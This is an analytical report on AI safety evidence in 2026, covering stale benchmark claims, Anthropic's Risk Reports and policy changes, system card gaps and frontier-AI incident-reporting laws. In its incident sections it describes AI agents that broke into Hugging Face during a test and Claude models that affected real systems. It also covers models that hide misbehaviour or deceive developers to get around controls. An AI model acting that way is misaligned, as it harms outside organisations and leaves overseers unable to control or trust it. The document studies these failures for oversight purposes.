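This is awkward for safety because the reassuring claims are usually the negative ones. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which relied on evidence up to November 2025, states that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. In May 2026 METR judged that agents inside leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. Bengio, by then speaking for the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system.

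The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The second edition defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it, and the attack on Hugging Face eventually stopped. The UN panel also counts situations in which people can't reliably direct or stop a system. Still, anyone who relied on the February sentence in August would have badly misjudged the situation.

Less dramatic figures also get repeated as if they were current. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, a Kenyan news article about the second edition, repeats the report's figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems without dating it or indicating that it can be no newer than November 2025.

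### Stating what was tested and refreshing selectively

The easiest remedy is for researchers to state exactly what they tested, with which settings and when. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for this, called VERSIO-AI. Settings matter because small handicaps can accumulate. If nine choices, such as giving the model no tools or switching its reasoning off, each reduce its performance by 5% and act independently, the test measures only 63% of what the model can do. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that this is only an illustration, because real settings interact. Few papers include enough information for readers to judge the effect. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was on.

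A checklist may not achieve much by itself. Medical reporting guidelines already require trials of AI systems to specify the version, but half of the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined didn't identify the system precisely enough. Journals could refuse to publish papers that leave this out. Gringras and Salahshoor want editors to enforce the checklist, and they want funders to make disclosure a condition of grants and pay for access to the models. Paying for access seems particularly useful, because cost may be one reason researchers test weaker models.

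Reporting has at least improved. In the medical study, the share of papers that identified the system tested rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026. That study accepted an access date or a single technical setting as identification. Iacono used a much stricter rule, which required something like a dated snapshot of the model, and found that only 7 of 40 records met it.

The other remedy is to update only the claims that depend on current models. Iacono argues that rerunning whole studies after every release would be costly and often unnecessary. Researchers could instead list the newer models released by the time a journal accepted the paper, and retest part of the material if the conclusion might change. Only 3 of the 40 records clearly included evidence updated with a newer model.

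Such a retest can be small. Suppose a study found that a model answered 50% of 1,000 questions correctly, and its successor gets 70 right out of a random 100 of them. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so this result is enough to show that the old figure no longer describes the newest model. A score of 55 would be too close to the old figure to show a change. The sample should include questions that the old model got right, because retesting only its failures can show improvement but not decline. Iacono also recommends publishing the new result alongside the old one, so that the original measurement stays on record.

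Trials that take years are harder to update. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest choosing the newest model when the trial is registered, or treating the model as a replaceable part. Replacing it halfway keeps the trial current, but the result applies to a mixture of systems, and the trial may have too few patients to assess each one.

The International AI Safety Report could adopt both remedies without changing its yearly review. It could give the model name and test date beside every headline score, and mark the conclusions that one new model could overturn. A few people could then recheck those conclusions every month or two, and call on the full panel only when one no longer held.

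## What developers report about themselves

The International AI Safety Report relies partly on what developers publish about their own models. Developers publish this information mainly in system cards, which accompany new models, and periodic reports, which cover a company's important models together. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a detailed example of periodic reports.

| | System card | Anthropic's Risk Report |
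|---|---|---|
| When it is due | When a model comes out | Every three to six months |
| What it covers | One model or a small family | All public models, and internal ones that add significant risk |
| Main contents | Test results, limits and safeguards | The same, plus the company's case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Main gap | Changes between releases | Models released after the cut-off |

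A system card gives people fresh evidence just as they start using a model, but the launch date limits the time for testing. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that testers sometimes work under significant time constraints before a release. A company can also skip the card, as xAI did when it released Grok 4.

### What Anthropic promised in 2026

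Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, introduced Risk Reports. In each one, Anthropic promises to explain how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what its tests found, how well its safeguards work, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its previous report, which gives readers a comparison over time that most system cards lack.

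Between reports, Anthropic has to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, so it partly controls this deadline.

The policy also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

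The same revision dropped the earlier pledge to hold back models without adequate safeguards regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor.

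Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The person who led the policy's rewrite added, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. This statement may be sincere, but outsiders can't test whether it is.

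### Whether the reports arrive on time

The first Risk Report came out in late February 2026 and the second on 14 August, just within the six-month limit. A third is due by mid-February 2027.

Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This 30-day lag is the longest the policy allows, under a rule Anthropic had introduced only on 8 July. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the report would have had to cover every model that was public on the day it appeared, including Claude Opus 5. Under the new rule, it did not have to cover Opus 5, which came out after the cut-off, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

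Anthropic said the change would let its staff write more thorough reports without having to add recent developments at short notice. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

With a 30-day lag and a new report every six months, the evidence available to readers would be about 17 weeks old on average. Publishing every three months would cut that to 11 weeks, which is still longer than the seven weeks a leading model usually stays ahead. The analyses between reports are therefore essential, at least for new models.

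Anthropic had already relaxed a testing schedule in 2024, when it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). It said the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent testing over better methods. This is a serious argument against very short intervals, but it is less convincing coming from the company that missed the deadline.

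The record on the Roadmap is mixed but fairly good. Anthropic aimed to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programme by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Another goal, on extreme security measures, was due on 30 September. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it believed it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". Readers can easily check the dates, but they mostly have to trust Anthropic's own assessment of whether it met the goals.

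Anthropic also called one July change to the Roadmap a clarification, though it seems to have made the goal easier. The company had planned to update Claude's public constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, within 90 days of relevant internal updates. The 90 days now start only when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text. The log includes both versions, so readers don't have to compare old pages to find the change.

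OpenAI has a third format, the Safety Evaluations Hub, which is a web page of test results. The company said it would update the page "periodically", which sets no deadline, so readers can't tell when an update is late.

### What the first outside review found

Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report.

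METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report, which assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, but not because of Anthropic's evidence. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

Much of the problem was a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the wording of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

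METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic planned changes to the public report, which METR covered in a second review. In that review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the support for the conclusion inadequate.

A reader without METR's review would have seen a correct conclusion and had little reason to question the evidence. The review came out on 8 May, about ten weeks after the report, and until then readers had only Anthropic's own assessment.

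### Bad news in the August report

Developers sometimes report unfavorable information about themselves. In its second Risk Report, Anthropic rated its own safety worse than it had in February. It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that from public documents or by testing the released models.

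The 186-page report also disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to thezvi. A system card for a public model would normally omit this kind of comparison, although it shows how quickly capabilities are growing inside the company.

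Anthropic also reported weak results. It measured how much other models gained from training on transcripts of Claude's work. Its defences clearly reduced the gain on coding and cyber tests, but the results in biology were mixed. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), quotes the company as calling these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

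The number of problems a company discloses is a poor indicator because it penalises companies for being candid, as OpenAI found in the AI Safety Index. Better indicators are whether the company found a problem quickly and fixed it, and whether the same problem appears in the next report.

### Why system cards are hard to compare

Reed and colleagues examined the chemical and biological tests in the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know to interpret a test, such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and how well human experts did. In most cases, two of the three researchers scored a test separately, then all three settled any disagreements.

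The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Claude Opus 4's card met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Gemini's met at most 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one card, so the companies could improve their cards a good deal by copying one another.

No card met any of the other seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question or fully described how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model. None specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion. This is probably the most serious omission, because a company that doesn't decide in advance which score would be alarming can explain away almost any score afterwards.

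The cards also omitted different information. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for a virology test but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Readers of the Gemini card could see only that the model beat earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

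Even the same test can mean different things in different cards. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Anthropic used a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. The choice affects the apparent progress between two OpenAI models:

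| Version | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's card) | 59% | 59% |
| Find all correct answers (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% |

In OpenAI's card, o3 seemed no better than its predecessor, but it was clearly better on the harder version of the test. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which SecureBio published after the card came out. Still, OpenAI's 59% can't be compared directly with a score in Anthropic's card, because the two scores come from different tests.

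Reed and colleagues deliberately chose three of the most detailed cards available, so their findings don't describe the whole industry. All three cards predate STREAM, so the companies were not ignoring a standard they knew about. McCaslin was also the lead author of STREAM. The study is better evidence about what was missing in 2025 than about today's cards, and someone should repeat it on the cards for current flagship models.

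In the AI Index's table of public benchmarks for safety, only 5 of the 63 entries contain a result, compared with 36 in the matching table for capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI pointed out the same gap in its 2024 and 2025 editions.

This gap is partly excusable because what counts as fair treatment in a hiring tool may not apply in a clinic, so a universal fairness score may not mean much. But Stanford HAI notes that tests of refusals and jailbreak resistance apply more uniformly, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongReject, which is such a test. The big public testing platforms don't fill the gap either, since they mostly measure reasoning, coding and mathematics.

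### When a company redefines its own thresholds

Anthropic revised its policy four times between the first two Risk Reports, and some of the revisions changed what its conclusions mean.

Version 3.0 set a threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate. Doubling the rate is a high bar because growth compounds. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would raise it to 81-fold (9 × 9).

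Version 3.4 has two alternative tests. The first is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether the overall pace of progress has doubled, or probably will, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic added that a model would not meet the second test if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it by as much.

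That makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, but readers would then learn little from a "not crossed" verdict about how much of the research AI already does.

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, making one part harder to meet and another easier. A model must now substitute for scarce experts, not just help attackers "significantly". The weapon no longer has to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19, since comparable damage is enough. These changes make it hard to tell whether a model is more likely to cross the new threshold than the old one. Scoring the same model against both versions would show the effect, as it would for a revised index.

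### Data that only the companies hold

Some of the most useful evidence comes from developers' internal records rather than from testing models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track how far AI is taking over AI research and with what consequences. Several depend on internal records, such as those of how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often those systems try to subvert the research process.

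Chan and colleagues are concerned that automation could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. They suggest that safety may be harder to automate because it is harder to measure. A programmer can quickly check whether a model's code runs faster, but a model that seems to have stopped misbehaving may have learned to hide it.

They recommend three ways for companies to compare the two kinds of research:

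| Method | What the company would compare | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research tasks | Models' scores on safety tasks and capability tasks | Lower |
| Staff surveys | How much faster safety and capability researchers think AI makes them | Lower |
| Controlled trials | Measured results from people and AI on both kinds of task | Much higher |

Suppose AI makes safety researchers 20% more productive and capability researchers 50% more productive. If both teams keep the same staff, the ratio of safety work to capability work falls by a fifth (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8). The company could truthfully report that its safety team was achieving more than before, but it would need 25% more safety researchers to restore the old ratio.

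Surveys are cheap, but METR's review shows that they can be badly wrong, and its earlier research found that people struggle to estimate these effects. Trials are more reliable but slow. A company could run a small trial once a year and use the results to correct more frequent surveys.

Chan and colleagues also consider what they call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by providing better tools for catching errors. No single metric captures the gap, but it would be a strong warning if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

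Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and possibly release only industry-wide aggregates. They suggest this for data on attempted subversion, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, the division of computing power and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Aggregates would protect trade secrets while still showing trends.

An aggregate figure couldn't show which companies were improving. Total reported incidents might fall from 100 to 80 even if one of five companies got much worse. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a total could also reveal individual companies' figures. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Governments would need enough participants to prevent this, and would probably have to give regulators the figures for each company.

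### When Claude measures Claude's work

Anthropic already publishes one internal measure, its R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led", under human supervision, less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models for the ratings.

Claude may overestimate its own contribution, though the low February figure offers some reassurance. If a single rater, applying the same rule, had wrongly credited Claude with leading a tenth of the work, the February result would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. A constant bias of that kind therefore can't explain a rise to 26%, but a more lenient rater in August or a growing number of borderline cases could.

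The index also depends on which tasks are in the denominator. Suppose people lead 100 tasks in February, and by August Claude leads another 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. If the index counted tasks equally, Claude's share would rise from zero to 26%, although people would still lead every task they led before. Weighting tasks by how long they would take a person would help, if someone could estimate those times reliably.

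Anthropic could test the index without making its research public. Outsiders bound by confidentiality could rate a random sample of 200 pieces of work without seeing the model's ratings. If they found that Claude led 26% of the sample, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, too wide to confirm the exact figure but narrow enough to rule out 1%. Anthropic could also have the February rater score some of the August work, to check whether the standard had changed.

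The index gives a single figure for the share of all research that Claude leads. Even if that figure is accurate, it can't show whether Claude leads a larger share of the work on capabilities than on safety, which is the comparison Chan and colleagues care about.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Anthropic lists four main reasons for withholding parts of a Risk Report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The public safety argument is strong where details of a weak safeguard would help an attacker. The intellectual property argument is harder to judge, because a company can have a real secret and also find it convenient to keep quiet. Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix in the contents list of its February report.

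Anthropic shows the full report, except for legally restricted material, to outside reviewers. They assess whether the redactions were reasonable and can publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Since July, Anthropic has also had to disclose every redaction and try to give a brief reason. This seems better than publishing everything or asking the public to trust the company.

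The weak point in Anthropic's policy is who decides when outside review is compulsory. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if its models cross the automated research threshold and the redactions would stop a reader from judging its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition applies. The second applies if any one of the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) believes it does.

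thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Anthropic has partly answered this. Since April the trust has been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. But in July Anthropic reduced the guaranteed internal audience for the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer employees can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

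Developers' reports also omit incidents the developers haven't noticed. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident in which Claude models affected real systems during tests had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

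That may be too harsh, since Anthropic did find the incidents once it looked. But a coverage date can't ensure that a report includes incidents the developer hasn't yet found. The first incident happened in April, and Anthropic started looking only eight days after the Risk Report's cut-off of 15 July. An honest report on the whole period could still have missed that incident, even with better rules on redaction.

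### Evaluators inside the companies

Third-party evaluators embedded in a company might catch such failures sooner. On 12 September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

The pledges go further than the review process in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, where outsiders receive a finished report and can ask follow-up questions. An embedded evaluator could look at logs the company hadn't chosen to report, even before the company knew of a problem. METR had already placed a researcher inside Anthropic for its Frontier Risk Report, so embedding evaluators is practical at least for short periods.

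Evaluators who depend on a company for their desks and access may hesitate to criticise it, and close contact can make them sympathetic to its problems. Some conflict-of-interest rules from the Risk Reports would apply to them too. Fixing the length of each appointment in advance would also help, so that a company couldn't quietly end one after an unwelcome finding.

Outsiders can judge whether the companies are keeping these pledges only if each company publishes who the evaluators are, when they started, which systems and records they can see, and whether they can publish without the company's approval. The evaluators could then report at fixed intervals, even when they have found nothing, and list any access requests the company refused.

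## Legal reporting deadlines and incident disclosure

Anthropic could give itself an extra 30 days for its Risk Reports because its own policy set the deadline. Governments have begun to set deadlines that developers can't change. The rules that matter most for frontier developers are California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

### Which duties bind now

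The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for developers' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta didn't sign, so it has to prove by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act requires every provider of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code sets the exact number of days. The European Commission has expected signatories to follow the code since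 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois' audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

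| Duty | California | EU code | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Report on a new model | Public, no later than release | To the EU's AI Office by release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable risk summaries |
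| Changed safety framework | Public, with a justification, within 30 days | To the AI Office within 5 working days, with a changelog | As in California | As in California |
| Periodic risk report | Summary of risk from internal use, to the state every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Updated report on the most capable models, to the AI Office at least every 6 months, with exceptions | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule | As in New York |
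| Incident | 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit of compliance | None | None | None | Yearly, published with redactions within 30 days |
| Government's summary of incidents | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | None | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2029 |

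The EU column comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025), and the New York column from the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026). The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as passed by the state senate. The signed law kept the 72-hour deadline and the regular summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

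### Who sees the reports

Companies disclose the most to the public when they release a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries at that point of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A system card can contain these summaries. If Grok 4 was above the computing threshold, xAI could not legally release it today without publishing them.

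For each relevant test, the EU's Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs and, where applicable, a comparison with human performance. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The system cards that Reed and colleagues examined included neither sample questions nor such conditions, so the EU's AI Office may now have evidence that outside readers lack. Developers need to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

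California requires no public report on a model that a company uses only internally, because the duty to publish starts when outsiders get the model for ordinary use. The developer instead sends the state a confidential summary every three months. If the developer files promptly, the state's evidence is about six and a half weeks old on average, which is more recent than the evidence in the AI Safety Index, the transparency index or Anthropic's Risk Reports.

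SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks but not to list them. Even a long explanation can leave out a lot, as Zhu's silent revision rates show. The EU requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, which is closer to what readers need, but developers send it to the AI Office rather than to the public.

SB 53 also makes a large developer's published framework binding. If the company breaks its own rules, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the embarrassment probably matters more than the money. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to use words like "may" that make a framework harder to violate. Frameworks scored from 2026 onwards will therefore probably be somewhat less firm, even at companies whose practices haven't changed.

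Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. These audits would help with the main weakness of scoring frameworks, that outsiders can read a company's promises but can't check its conduct. But an auditor could find that a company had followed its own framework without judging whether the framework was any good.

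### What the duties add to the evidence

Legal duties require companies to report when specified events happen, so the evidence arrives when people need it. They also widen coverage, because companies above the legal thresholds have to report, even if they ignore the AI Safety Index's survey or decline to take part in the transparency index. SB 53 also prohibits these companies from knowingly making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

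The records should also be easier to compare than voluntary ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, and their definitions of a critical safety incident are almost word for word the same. Levi and colleagues call the laws a patchwork, which is also fair, since the deadlines and the authorities that receive the reports differ. For an indicator, the shared definition matters more because an incident that counts in California will also count in New York and Illinois.

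The Future of Life Institute (2025) already covers these duties in its index. It gave its reviewers an indicator on how companies report serious incidents, with a summary of the EU code's deadlines. Such an indicator is more informative about companies that go beyond the law, because every company subject to the law has to meet the minimum.

### What they leave out

All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public records laws. The public will get a yearly summary with company names removed. An incident in February 2027 might first appear in California's summary for January 2028. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, particularly while a weakness can still be exploited, but it is harder to justify permanently withholding the number of incidents at each company.

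The definition of an incident is also narrow. Under the state laws, a critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

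Under SB 53, a developer might not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief used them to cause $500 million of damage but hurt no one. The law's whistleblower section has a separate definition of an incident, which would cover this theft because property damage is enough.

The EU code covers more, including serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, the code leaves open the criteria for what counts as a serious incident. The code defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to report near misses separately, but a near miss can oblige them to update the Model Report, and patterns of near misses belong in the report on any related incident. The state laws don't mention near misses.

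Other terms leave developers some discretion. California requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications qualify. Anthropic, for instance, decides at least at first whether the improved version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested was substantially modified.

Size thresholds exempt some developers from some or all of the requirements. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model above the computing threshold and owe California only basic facts about it and reports of critical incidents, not a framework or risk assessments. A company that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power might owe nothing. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether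 to change the definitions. Changing them would help keep the law current but could also change which developers the incident count covers.

California and the EU also use different reporting formats. California's form has four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The EU code lists nine, including the root cause and the chain of events. The Commission has published a template for these reports (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*), and the American states could save work for everyone by accepting it. Without shared fields, nobody can combine the two sets of records to find, for example, what proportion of incidents began during testing.

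### First filings and enforcement

The most visible products of SB 53 so far are frameworks and system cards, which many companies were already publishing voluntarily. The first official summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. No enforcement case seems to have made the news by late November 2026, but that is weak evidence that companies are complying. People outside the state government can't tell whether a confidential report was filed on time, so they wouldn't notice most violations.

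How well the law works will depend on decisions California is still making. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, argues that these decisions will affect AI governance well beyond the state. A week later, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

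### The Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, events unfolded as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 8 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish full reports | 44 |

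The detection and disclosure delays had different causes. OpenAI discovered the attack seven days after it ended. The disclosure delay was one day for the basic fact and 37 days for a full account.

OpenAI's first disclosure was faster than any of the legal deadlines would have required. Counting from 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. Five weeks is also reasonable for a thorough investigation. But the detection delay is troubling, because the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own system was responsible.

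None of the deadlines would have shortened that week, because they all start when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to suspect it. A company with poor monitoring can therefore take months to find an incident and still report it on time, while one that searches hard has more to report. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, police reports and research papers, and to tell users how to report them.

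Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, the law's author, called that omission a mistake. The break-in fell outside the law's definition because nobody died or was injured, and the fourth category requires deception aimed at the developer itself, whereas the victim was another company.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This is a good proposal because it aims at detection, but it would work better if developers also had to report what they find.

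Anthropic started looking for similar incidents of its own only after OpenAI's announcement, which shows why some of these reports should be public. A confidential filing with the state of California would probably not have prompted Anthropic to look.

### The Medicare portal case

The other incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

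That figure alone doesn't show whether the company responsible was slow to notice or slow to tell. Everything depends on the date of discovery, as three hypothetical dates illustrate:

| If the company found out on | Detection delay | Disclosure delay | Deadlines met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | 2 days | 82 days | None |
| 1 September | 75 days | 9 days | California's 15 days |
| 8 September | 82 days | 2 days | All, including the EU code's 5 days and New York's 72 hours |

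If the company discovered the incident on the first date, it would have had good monitoring but kept quiet for almost three months. If it discovered the incident on the last date, it would have reported promptly after failing to notice for almost three months. A disclosure rule would address the first problem and better logs the second, but an indicator that recorded only "84 days" would not distinguish between them. Every incident report should therefore give three dates: when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when it told the authorities. California's form requires only the date of the incident.

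This section uses the deadlines only as benchmarks. They cover reports to American and European authorities, so a company could have met all of them without informing the Australian government.

### When a rising count is good news

Incident databases already show steep rises, and official counts will soon join them. A count is the product of several things that can move in different directions:

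reported incidents = amount of use × incident rate × share detected × share reported

Suppose a developer makes its agents safer while customers use them more, and a new law improves monitoring and reporting:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent work | 10 million | 30 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 2 | 1 |
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 30 |
| Share the developer detects | 50% | 80% |
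| Share of those it reports | 40% | 75% |
| Reported incidents | 4 | 18 |
| Reported incidents per million hours | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agents have become twice as safe per hour of use, but the number of reported incidents has risen to four and a half times its old level. Dividing by hours of use removes the effect of growth, yet the reported rate still rises by half because the developer is finding and reporting a larger share of incidents. A denominator is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

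Hours of agent work are a better denominator for incident rates than users or models, since one user may run a thousand agents. Counting only the hours in which agents could reach outside systems, and counting testing separately from customer use, would be better still. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rate based on customers' hours would measure that incident against the wrong activity.

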